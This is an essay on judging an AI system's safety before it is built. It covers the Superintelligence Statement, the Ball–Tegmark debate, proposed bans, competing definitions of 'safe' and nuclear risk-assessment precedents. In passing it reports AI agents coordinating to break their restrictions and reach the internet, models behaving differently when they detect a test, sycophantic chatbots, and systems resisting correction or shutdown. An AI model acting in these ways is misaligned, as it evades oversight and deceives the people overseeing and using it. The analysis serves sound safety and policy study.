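# Judging whether an AI system is safe before it is built

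## The demand for proof of safety before building

A prospective assessment of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a judgement about its safety made before the system exists. Engineers routinely make these judgements about bridges and power stations. AI developers mostly build a system first, then test it to find out what it can do. As AI systems have grown more powerful, scientists, campaigners and legislators have pressed developers to show, before building a system, that it will be safe. People disagree about whether and how this can be done.

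The best-known version of the demand is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" strong public buy-in and a broad scientific consensus "that it will be done safely and controllably". They define superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". More than 71,000 people have signed. They come from well outside the usual circle of AI researchers, as O'Brien (2025) reported at the launch in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*.

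The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the signatories, denied that this was a ban in the usual sense. The organisers' press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes him describing it as a requirement of adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think might cause human extinction. In the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% backed the status quo. But because scientists would have to agree that development *will* go safely, they would have to judge a system that none of them had seen.

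### How developers make a frontier model

That verdict is hard to reach because of how developers make these systems. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability reached so far, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its core is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. The network takes in text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability of each possible next token.

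The first stage, pretraining, starts with random parameters. A training program feeds the network passages from an enormous collection of text and computer code, and checks the probability *p* that the network gave to the actual next token. The error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is one and grows as *p* falls. The program then nudges every parameter in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Researchers call the average error log-perplexity, or cross-entropy loss.

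A pretrained network continues text, which is not yet very useful. Post-training is the training that follows, and it turns the network into an assistant or an agent. Developers usually start by training it on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model then makes many attempts at a task, and a scoring procedure rates each one. The score may come from human raters, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. The training program adjusts the parameters so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

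Developers choose the data, the shape of the network, the amount of computing power and the scoring, but they do not write in abilities such as translating Welsh or finding a flaw in a bank's software. These abilities arise because they help to lower the error or raise the score. For example, a function that can work out what a program does will predict the program's next line better than one that cannot. No one can yet get a full list of abilities from the finished parameters. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by the British campaign group ControlAI, likewise defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour "in ways not fully specified in advance by its developers".

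So developers look for the abilities afterwards, using structured tests called evaluations. An evaluation can test capability, propensity, or safeguards, and arguments about safety go wrong when people confuse the three. Capability is what a model can do when it, or the person using it, tries. Propensity is what the model tends to do when left to act. A safeguard is any measure that reduces the harm a model can do, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its output, monitoring it, or guarding its parameters against theft.

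Finding flaws in a bank's software is a capability, and one success in a test is enough to show that a model has it. Repeated failures are much weaker evidence that it doesn't, since the testers may not have tried hard enough to draw the ability out (an effort called elicitation). Whether the model would break into the bank when asked only to tidy a spreadsheet is a question of propensity. Testers can sample only some of the situations in which that might happen, and a model that can distinguish a test from real use may behave differently in the two. Whether a criminal can get the model's help depends on its safeguards, and a test of those is only as good as the attackers who take part in it.

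### The dispute over the Statement

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, became the Statement's most prominent critic. In an interview with Wiblin, Ball called it very likely that some form of superintelligence will arrive in under 20 years. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reprinted an exchange in which Ball said that a flat "we shouldn't do this ever" would have drawn no protest. Ball was worried by the idea of a ban "until proven safe" and could not see how research would proceed under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the Statement, was surprised, having taken the condition for a concession to people like Ball. Another participant, Simeon, replied that developers can prove safety before building. Zvi, also a signatory, doubted that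 anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and thought the realistic aim was to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as people do with most other things. This is a much weaker demand than proof, and it leaves open what level is acceptable.

Ball debated this with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, on a podcast on 21 November 2025. The host, Shapira, published a transcript as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. In Ball's example, the best model today is GPT-5, and lawmakers permit GPT-6 but decide that GPT-7 is too frightening. Somebody then has to find out whether GPT-7 would be safe. Ball argued that nobody can do that research "speculatively", because researchers have to study the system in a constrained setting, which means building "at least big parts of it". On this account, the condition for lifting the ban can be met only by making an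 exception to it. Ball argued that only a specially licensed group could do the research under a ban, and that this group would hold a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, which he considers a danger in itself.

Tegmark answered that other industries already follow such a rule. A company that wants to sell a drug or an aircraft in the United States must convince independent experts with no financial stake that the benefits outweigh the harms. Without defining superintelligence, the law can list the harms that society will not accept, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the government. The company must then show that its system will not cause them. If it cannot, it is denied approval but may reapply when it can.

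Ball replied that regulators generally ask for positive statements, not proof of a negative. An aircraft maker does not have to prove that its plane will never crash. It has to make specific claims, mostly about subsystems, such as that the metal in a turbine has a certain chemistry, that this chemistry conforms to a standard, and that the firm that made it has a named person in charge of risk. Tegmark agreed with the description but thought it supported the opposite conclusion. He said the government sets a target, such as flight hours per failure, and the company works out how to meet it. Ball then asked what the positive statements would be for systems that are "by their very nature extremely general", and Tegmark's list of forbidden outcomes does not really answer that.

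Ball has the stronger argument on this point. Certifying an aircraft part by part works because engineers know how the properties of the parts add up to the behaviour of the whole. A neural network has no parts that can be certified this way. Its developer can make positive statements about the training data, the security of the building or the monitoring software, but these describe the model's surroundings. Tegmark is right that somebody must carry the burden of proof, and there are good reasons to put it on the maker. But assigning the burden only settles who loses when the evidence is missing, and does not supply that evidence.

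The industries Tegmark compares with AI also differ in when approval comes. A drug company makes a drug and tests it on volunteers before the regulator decides whether it can be sold. A restaurant has a kitchen before an inspector visits. Of the industries Tegmark named, only nuclear power clearly requires a company to make its safety case before construction starts. The comparison with drugs therefore supports a check before release, whereas the Statement's signatories want one before development. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in the US Congress in September 2026 includes both checks. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), developers would submit plans to a new federal department before development and would need its final approval before public deployment.

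That bill also bears on another of Ball's predictions, that any legal definition of superintelligence would catch systems people want. His example was a machine that had largely solved mathematics and could out-argue any lawyer without endangering anybody. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary, the bill covers any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", a far lower bar than the Statement's. Roll Call reports that it would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics" such as the capacity to deceive humans, which a model may have without any propensity to use it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban.

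ControlAI's lawyers took the opposite approach, closer to Tegmark's. Their draft, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the UK Parliament, defines superintelligence by its power to neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. (Bills of this type very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes.) The definition excludes Ball's harmless mathematician, but it also means a developer has to forecast what a system could do to a police force to know whether building it is a crime. The draft addresses this by presuming a substantial risk wherever someone's work has materially improved certain listed AI skills, such as hacking or manipulating people, but an improvement can be measured only once a model exists.

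Neither bill keeps the Statement's condition for ending the ban. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause for other advanced AI, and the British draft has no clause for lifting its prohibition. This is close to the "never" that Ball claimed to mind less. A permanent ban removes the problem of proof, since nobody has to assess a system that nobody may ever build, but it also forgoes whatever good a safe superintelligence might have done. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes the bill because the ban is permanent, but allows that a pause of some years may be necessary, until there are better ideas about regulation and alignment. Such a pause would again depend on a condition, and someone would have to judge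 when it was met.

### The circle between testing and building

The underlying problem is circular. Developers can't test whether a system is safe until they have built it, but to build it safely they need to know the result beforehand.

The usual way to break the circle is to build the system in isolation, test it there, and release it only if it passes. Ball's "constrained setting" is a version of this. It works as long as building and testing do no harm themselves. An incident that came to light in July 2026 put that assumption in doubt. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own, sent each other tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the restrictions OpenAI had placed on them. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. A closed test relies on the same sort of restrictions, and these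 had not held. This was one incident, and far from a catastrophe, but the agents involved were nowhere near superintelligent. Four nonprofits have since asked a Californian court to stop five companies from developing new models at all. Their complaint cites recent cyberattacks by AI systems, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

How much the circle matters depends on how much harm a failed test would do. Tegmark accepted that societies learned to handle fire and cars by making mistakes and then correcting them. But he argued that this method stops working when a technology is so powerful that even one mistake is unacceptable, which is why nobody may buy a hydrogen bomb to experiment with. Ball's reply was partly about how likely such a disaster is. In Shapira's transcript, Ball puts the chance that AI systems take control and kill large numbers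 of people at around 0.01%, while Tegmark puts the chance of losing control, if there is no regulation, above 90%. Building a system in order to test it carries little risk if Ball is right, but is reckless if Tegmark is anywhere near right. Neither estimate is based on an observed failure rate, because there is no record of superintelligences from which to calculate one.

Ball added that no leading company would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug, would not have sold it either if they had known it caused severe birth defects. This is a good answer, because Ball's reassurance holds only if the danger is visible in time, and whether it would be is what is in question.

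### Three cases that people confuse

Ball's phrase "big parts of it" leaves open the possibility that developers can learn about a planned system from an existing, less dangerous one. How much they can learn depends on how the two systems are related, and people in the debate often confuse three different situations.

In the mildest case, a developer plans the next model of a known kind, such as GPT-6 after GPT-5, with the same sort of network and training but somewhat more data and computing power. The main components already exist. The developer can test the previous model, which is closely related, and can pause training at intervals to test the unfinished one. The new model could still bring surprises, but the step is small, and the demand for proof before building is only mildly circular.

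A much stronger model of the same kind is harder to judge, even if it is built the same way, because every test to date has been on weaker models and the extra ability can make those results a poor guide. A filter that holds against today's model may not hold against one that is far better at finding holes in filters. Good behaviour in a test is also weaker evidence once a model can reliably recognise tests. Trends from existing models may well continue, but nobody has data from models that strong to check.

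The Statement's definition mentions only performance, so it covers designs nobody has thought of yet as well as giant language models. For a system of unknown design, there is no similar system to test and no trend to extend, and Ball's claim that researchers must build large parts of it first is most plausible here. Before building, researchers can examine only the design itself, once somebody proposes one. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, another signatory, seems to have this in mind when he calls, in Hardin's release, for research into how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". The hope is to choose a design because its safety can be argued on paper.

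A prospective assessment involves the same steps in all three cases, though the evidence for each step gets thinner the more the planned system differs from existing ones. The assessors define "safe". They reason from what they know of the design, forecast the system's capabilities, and use present models to estimate how it will tend to behave and how well its safeguards will hold. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which stated safeguards become necessary. They then write this up as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system will be acceptably safe in a stated setting. Finally, the developer, or a government on its behalf, makes a binding commitment to stop or wait if the argument fails.

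## What "safe" can mean when the design is unknown

The *Statement on Superintelligence* uses "safely and controllably" as its condition but defines neither word. People who write about AI risk use at least six definitions of "safe". Each requires different evidence, and a plan can meet one definition but fail another.

### A standard that a system could fail

The risk researcher David Manheim argues, in *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, that most talk of safe AI models has no clear meaning. Engineers begin by writing down what a product must and must not do, and then test whether it complies. The maker of a metal rod, for example, can rate it for a certain load, for a certain time, within a certain range of temperatures. A rod that bends under that load has failed. The same rod may be acceptable in one temperature range and not in another, so an engineer calls it safe only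 for a particular use. Language models have no such rating. Testers can look for known faults, but nobody has stated what the model must do or where people must not use it, so there is no bar for it to miss. Manheim concludes that without a standard, checking a model's safety is meaningless. (The post is not quite consistent here. Its title implies that such a model is neither safe nor unsafe, yet the text calls a model unsafe if its maker releases it without saying what it is safe for.)

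In the comments, one reader objected by imagining the same rod fitted to a car in two worlds, only one of which had a standard for rods. The car would be equally safe in both, though using the unrated rod would be foolish. Another pointed out that people can discuss when a bear is safe even though there is no standard for grizzly bears. People also don't need a specification to see that an AI system that killed almost all life on Earth would be unsafe. For these readers, a standard serves an informal idea of safety that people already have, and a standard that plainly dangerous systems can meet is a bad one. Manheim accepted that a system can be safe without anyone knowing it, but made the narrower claim that nobody can call a system safe in some respect without being able to say what would count as unsafe in that respect.

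The narrower claim is better, and it is enough for assessing a system before it is built. A bear exists whether or not anyone has written a standard for it, so its danger is a fact that people can discover. Assessors of a planned AI system have only claims about it, because the system does not exist yet, and Manheim is right that anyone making such claims should state what would show them to be wrong.

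Engineers call the two things in dispute verification and validation. Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, the written statement of how it must behave. Validation means checking whether the specification itself describes what users and society need. Manheim's critics were in effect worried about validation.

Under the definition that goes with this practice, a system is safe if its behaviour meets the specification in every situation of a stated kind. Assessors therefore need a complete specification, a defined set of situations, and a way to check behaviour across all of them. For a general-purpose agent, the situations include nearly anything a person can do with a computer. Rules about single requests can fail to prevent harm, because a user can split a dangerous job into steps that each look innocent. A system can also do exactly what its developers asked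 and still hurt people. Some chatbots trained to win users' approval learned to flatter them and encourage harmful beliefs. Those chatbots would have passed a check against the developers' stated aim, and only validation could have caught the fault.

Even a mathematical proof of conformity applies only to a description of the machine. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, gives an example. An engineer might prove from a circuit diagram that no program can change a certain memory cell. But in the "rowhammer" attack, a program rapidly rewrites the cells on either side, and the electromagnetic disturbance changes the protected cell anyway.

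### From a list of harms to a probability

Since nobody can write down everything a general system should do, an alternative is to write down what it must not cause. Tegmark proposes calling a system safe if it causes none of the harms on a fixed list. Lawmakers can draw up the list before anyone has a design, because it covers only outcomes. But a system could cause a harm they left out and still count as safe. Developers' own frameworks typically cover a narrow subset of severe and irreversible risks, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. One of Manheim's commenters thought that for a system that works through language, the list effectively has to read "All types of harm", which would leave assessors still having to work out what "safe" means.

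The word "cause" needs a definition too. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, start with the legal test of whether the harm would have happened without the model. This test alone would include a great many cases in which the model contributed only slightly, so they suggest, as one option, counting only direct effects. An attack by a malicious user would then count, but the hardship of workers who lose their jobs to AI would not. Many existing red lines are even vaguer. They forbid things like "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that this phrase comes with no number that would let regulators enforce it consistently.

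Read strictly, the list requires that the harms never happen. As Ball objected, not even an aircraft maker can promise that. Even Yudkowsky and Soares do not ask for such a guarantee. They write that a proof of good behaviour is probably impossible even in principle, and that they approve of society taking justified risks. Their complaint is about the size of the danger, which they see as closer to a car heading for a cliff than to one with faulty seatbelts.

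In an earlier post, *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (2022), Soares follows Yudkowsky in calling an artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) safe if the probability that its release kills over a billion people is at most 50%. He expected that anyone who could get the probability down to 50%, with a system powerful enough to matter, could then get it much lower, and he was not recommending that anyone accept a 50% risk. He thought nobody was close to reaching even that threshold.

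Soares's limit is a very lax risk threshold. Under a risk threshold, a system is safe if the probability that it causes harm of size *s* or worse within time *t* is at most *p*. In US aviation, for instance, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

The limit means little unless it specifies which risks it covers. Koessler and colleagues describe how US launch regulators used to set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). The regulators later switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same total. By contrast, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that AI companies' frameworks tend to judge each risk separately and often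 don't explain how to combine them. A developer who holds ten independent risks to 1% each accepts an almost 10% chance that at least one of the harms will happen. The limit also needs a suitable time period. Twelve months would suit a company's business cycle but would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

A risk threshold is the clearest of the six definitions, and a regulator can write one without knowing anything about the design. The probability is hard to estimate, though, because there have been few AI incidents to learn from, so estimates depend on modelling and expert judgement. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues would let risk thresholds inform decisions without dictating them, and would use them mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are easier to test. Estimates for a system of unknown design rest on even less evidence. Ball's 0.01% and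 Tegmark's 90% differ by a factor of 9,000, although they were estimating slightly different events.

### Who may set the level

Someone also has to choose *p*. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators have set it from the risks people accept in ordinary activities such as driving, by copying other industries, or by weighing costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied. Many limit a single person's risk of death to one in a million per year. They agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once, and no measurement could show whose limit is right. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, British rules on transporting dangerous substances accept a yearly probability of one in a million, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels require one in 100 billion.

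A risk per person that is tolerable from a chemical plant may be intolerable from an AI system that could kill everyone. If a plant exposes each of its 10,000 neighbours to a one-in-a-million chance of death per year, the expected toll is a hundredth of a death per year. An AI system with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone puts each person at the same risk, but the expected toll is about 8,000 deaths per year. After a plant accident, investigators find the cause and other plants change their practice, but if an AI system killed everyone at once, nobody would be left to learn from it.

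Some regulators already demand more than proportionate caution about large accidents. The Dutch nuclear rule allows a yearly probability of 10⁻⁵/*N*² for an accident that kills 10*N* people. The limit is one in 100,000 for ten deaths and one in a billion for 1,000 deaths, so an accident that kills a hundred times as many people must be ten thousand times less likely. For an accident that killed everyone, the limit would be about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ per year, though nobody wrote the rule for that purpose and nobody could check such a number. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed system for monitoring AI risk, instead defines risk as expected harm. By that measure, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone is no worse than eight certain deaths.

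Many AI researchers estimate a risk far above any of these limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. These estimates are opinions and may be badly wrong, but if they are even roughly right, regulators' choice between the British and Swiss limits hardly matters.

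People sometimes make a risk acceptable by consenting to it, as a test pilot does. The neighbours of an industrial plant can at least move away or vote for a stricter council, but nobody can move away from a harm to everyone, and most of the people exposed would own no share in the company that caused it. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should ideally set the acceptable level of risk, because they have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives when outsiders bear the risk. In US aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues note, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. But the concern about legitimacy also applies to national regulators, because a regulator in Washington answers to American voters, while a superintelligence that escaped control there would endanger people in every country.

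### Safe compared with what

Assessors often find it easier to estimate how much risk a system adds than how much there is in total. This marginal risk is the risk with the system minus the risk without it, and a system is safe under the marginal definition if the difference is zero or very small. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to models whose parameters anyone can download, assessing how much they add to what people could already do with older technology. European transport regulation contains a similar principle, that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Koessler and colleagues add that assessors should express the difference in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

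Whether a system counts as safe depends on the baseline its risk is compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. If the baseline is updated with every release, each new model can look only slightly riskier than the last while the total risk keeps rising.

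Some companies have gone further and compared themselves with their rivals. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework let it lower its safeguards if a rival released a highly capable model without comparable ones, provided that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This makes some sense, because a strict filter on one model achieves little if attackers can use another. But the company would have to judge a rival's model and safeguards from the outside, when it already struggles to judge its own. Williams and colleagues also point out that some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number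 of users, so a second careless company adds to the harm done by the first.

A commenter on the blog post *Marginal risk is BS* gave an example of how badly this definition can mislead. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligence. The first to succeed decides everyone's fate, and there is a 10% chance that its system is safe. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, and the chance of catastrophe is nine-tenths of that, about 89.3%. With only two developers, it would be 86.4%. The third adds 2.9 percentage points. Each developer can make the same calculation about itself, taking the other two as given, so all three would stay within a three-point limit despite the 89.3% chance of catastrophe.

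Some harms have no baseline for comparison. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates baselines from the historical frequency of events such as cyberattacks, but notes that none exists for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. In those cases the marginal risk is the whole risk, so assessors must again choose a threshold. Marginal risk is most useful for assessing the next model of a known kind, and for crimes that people already commit without the model.

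### Benefits and usefulness

A computer that is switched off would count as safe under every definition so far. Soares complains that people take "AI safety" to mean that humanity wins if it can build a safe but useless AGI, when the aim is a system that does some good. Under another definition, which accounts for usefulness, a system is safe enough if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms. Drug regulators apply a similar standard, as Tegmark said.

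Assessors who use this definition have to put benefits and harms into the same units. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators did this by borrowing a ratio of benefits to deaths from aviation, with company revenue as the measure of benefits. For AI, revenue would miss many of the benefits, since fundamental scientific advances may never show up in a company's revenue. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to dangerous and highly uncertain technologies, partly because it is hard to include harms that nobody can quantify. A plan can also pass the analysis when its benefits go to the company's customers and its harms fall on strangers. With superintelligence, assessors might have to weigh a cure for every disease against human extinction, and the result would depend on their guesses about both.

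In many industries, a risk above an upper limit is unacceptable however expensive it would be to reduce. Below that limit, the operator must keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth, a rule known as "as low as reasonably practicable". This seems a better model for AI than a single sum of costs and benefits, but regulators still have to choose the upper limit.

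### Keeping the power to stop it

The Statement's other word, "controllably", suggests that a system is safe if people can correct it or shut it down before it does serious damage. Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts such correction. This definition of safety suits an unknown design because people who can catch mistakes do not have to predict them all. A commenter on *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* similarly described safety as "an ongoing process that prevents bad outcomes", made up of several layers, including monitoring.

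Assessors would need to know whether the system would resist correction (its propensity), whether it could succeed (its capability), and whether anyone would notice in time. OpenAI was slow to discover its agents' breach in 2026, and an off switch does not help if nobody knows there is a problem. Some steps are also irreversible. For example, nobody can recall the copies of a model's parameters once a developer has published them.

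A controllable system can still do great harm on its owner's orders. A thief could use it as easily as its developer could, and so could a government that wanted to stay in power permanently. Ball's fear of a licensed monopoly is a fear of this kind of system. Control is therefore too narrow a definition of safety, but it is hard to do without as a condition for testing, because assessors who can reliably stop a system can limit the harm if they have misjudged it.

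### One planned agent, four verdicts

Suppose a company plans a general-purpose agent that will write software and run computer systems for businesses. (All figures in this example are invented.) Its forecasters worry about a cyberattack that kills 1,000 people, perhaps by cutting the power to hospitals. They put the yearly chance of such an attack at 1 in 10,000 with the technology of 2023, 5 in 10,000 with the rival agents now on sale, and 6 in 10,000 once the company's agent is also on sale.

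A regulator applies a risk threshold of 1 in a million per year for each system, which is the British figure for 1,000 deaths. The agent adds a risk of 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the threshold, so the plan fails. The forecasters assumed that a filter would stop 90% of attackers. If it stopped 99.9%, the added risk would fall to 1 in a million and the plan would pass, but nobody can test how well the filter works on this agent until the agent exists.

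The company's own policy uses marginal risk and lets a new product add up to 2 in 10,000. The plan passes if the baseline is a world with the rival agents in it, but fails if the baseline is 2023, because the risk is now 5 in 10,000 higher than it was then. The result also depends on what rivals will be selling on launch day, which is not yet known. If they have withdrawn their agents by then, attackers who would have used those may turn to the new one, and its contribution could rise well above the limit.

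An economist weighs expected benefits against expected harms. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of 1,000 deaths is an expected 0.1 deaths a year, so the plan passes easily if the agent would save ten lives a year by preventing errors in hospitals. That calculation omits the chance that people lose control of the agent and everyone dies. If that chance is one in a billion per year, it adds eight expected deaths a year and the plan still passes, but at one in 100 million it adds 80 and the plan fails. No known method can distinguish between those two probabilities for a system that nobody has built.

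The last assessor asks whether people will be able to stop the agent. The company's previous agent shut down on command in every test. Whether the new one will too depends on its propensities and on whether it can tell a test from real use, so this assessor cannot give a verdict.

After seeing these results, the company could choose marginal risk as its definition and go ahead. Koessler and colleagues want the acceptable level of risk fixed in advance to prevent this sort of motivated reasoning, and it makes sense to fix the definition and the baseline in advance too.

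## How reactors, bombs and colliders were judged before they ran

The forecasters in that example had to put numbers on a machine that did not yet exist. Nuclear engineers and physicists have had to do the same for real machines, some of which could have killed many people. Tegmark thinks AI companies should follow the nuclear industry. In Shapira's transcript, Tegmark claims that a company must by law calculate that the risk of a meltdown is "less than one in 10,000 years" before it starts building a reactor. Ball replied that the practice was "considerably more complicated".

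### How engineers calculate the risk of a meltdown

The calculation Tegmark means is a probabilistic risk assessment. A reactor's core keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so the fuel can melt if the cooling fails. Analysts estimate how often this will happen by working through every way they can think of that the cooling could fail.

Reactor analysts begin with a list of initiating events, such as a burst pipe or a power cut. The Code of Federal Regulations, which collects the rules of US federal agencies, lists human errors, equipment failures and external events among those to consider. For each event, the analysts draw an event tree. It branches wherever a safety system could either work or fail, and each path ends with the core either safe or damaged. To find the probability of failure at a branch, they draw a fault tree, which traces the failure back to the combinations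 of broken parts and human mistakes that could have caused it. They take the failure rates of the parts from tests and operating records.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a plant loses power from the grid once in 20 years. It has two diesel generators, and each fails to start one time in 50. If the failures are independent, both will fail one time in 2,500. But a shared cause, such as bad fuel in both tanks, disables both one time in 1,000, so the fault tree adds the two for a total of 1.4 in 1,000. The operators then fail to restore power in time on one occasion in ten. Multiplying along the path gives 0.05 × 0.0014 × 0.1, or seven in a million per year. Analysts add up the frequencies of all the paths that end in a damaged core to get the core damage frequency. They can then estimate how much radioactive material would escape and how many people it would harm.

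The bad fuel contributes more than twice as much to the result as the independent failures. An analyst who forgot it would get two in a million instead of seven, and couldn't find the mistake by checking the arithmetic.

Early regulators had no such numbers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* recounts that they made pessimistic assumptions about a set of hypothetical accidents and relied on defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection. WASH-1400, the first full quantitative study of risk for the type of reactor common in the United States, came out in October 1975. The study, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

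In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method of the Reactor Safety Study but found that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates of accident probabilities. The group could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979. Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted.

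One accident cannot refute an estimated frequency, and this one supported one finding by Rasmussen's team, that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe break regulators had concentrated on. The team's analysis was evidently better at ranking the dangers than at reliably estimating the total risk.

The NRC's own advisers came to a similar view in 1987, when they wrote of a "fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk". They attributed this to patchy data, imperfect physics and the "inevitable incompleteness" of any analysis. The NRC had already left sabotage out of its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring that risk. Its commissioners also agreed that safety depends heavily on how well people run a plant, which nobody could quantify in the same way.

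Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety engineering, has a more basic objection. She argues that reliable parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe system, because accidents often arise from the way working parts and people interact. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies this argument to AI. One of its examples is a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing the road. Investigators found that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a crossing truck, and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. A fault tree that covered only broken parts would have missed this accident, because nothing had broken.

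### Tegmark's one in 10,000

Tegmark's figure comes from an NRC document, but it has never been a legal requirement. In 1982 the NRC proposed that a reactor's yearly chance of a large-scale core melt should normally stay below one in 10,000. It kept the figure in 1983 for a two-year trial, during which its staff were not to use it in licensing. The NRC then dropped it from the final policy of 1986, which instead limits the risk to people living near a plant. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death for an average person living within a mile, and the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of fatal cancer for people within ten miles.

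In 1990 the commissioners called one in 10,000 "a very useful subsidiary benchmark", but decided that risk calculations were still too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. In *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, the NRC's executive director, Travers (2001), reminded the commissioners that even the 1986 policy "was not a regulation".

The current rules require a great deal of analysis but do not set that number. A company can have a standard reactor design certified before anyone builds it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Contents of applications; technical information*, the company must submit an "essentially complete" design, detailed enough for the NRC to settle every safety question about it, and describe its probabilistic risk assessment and the results. The NRC expects an "extremely low probability" of accidents that release significant amounts of radioactive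 material, but the rule does not define "extremely low". A newer, optional route, covered in the Code's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, requires risk measures and targets that are "acceptable to" the NRC. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53*, a think tank's analysis of that route, criticizes it for giving applicants no single standard of what is safe enough.

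Tegmark is right that a company has to quantify a reactor's risks at the design stage, but wrong that the law sets a numerical limit the result must meet. The NRC mainly uses the figure to judge its own regulations and proposed changes to existing plants.

Regulators also struggled to define the harm they wanted to prevent. The 1986 policy suggested that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of operation. NRC staff spent years trying to define "large", but found that any definition, combined with that frequency, would be far stricter than the limits on harm to people living nearby. In 1993 the commissioners let them stop. This suggests that Tegmark's plan to list the harms that society will not accept from AI would be difficult to carry out, since specialists could not settle on a definition even for a single hazard that they could measure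 with instruments.

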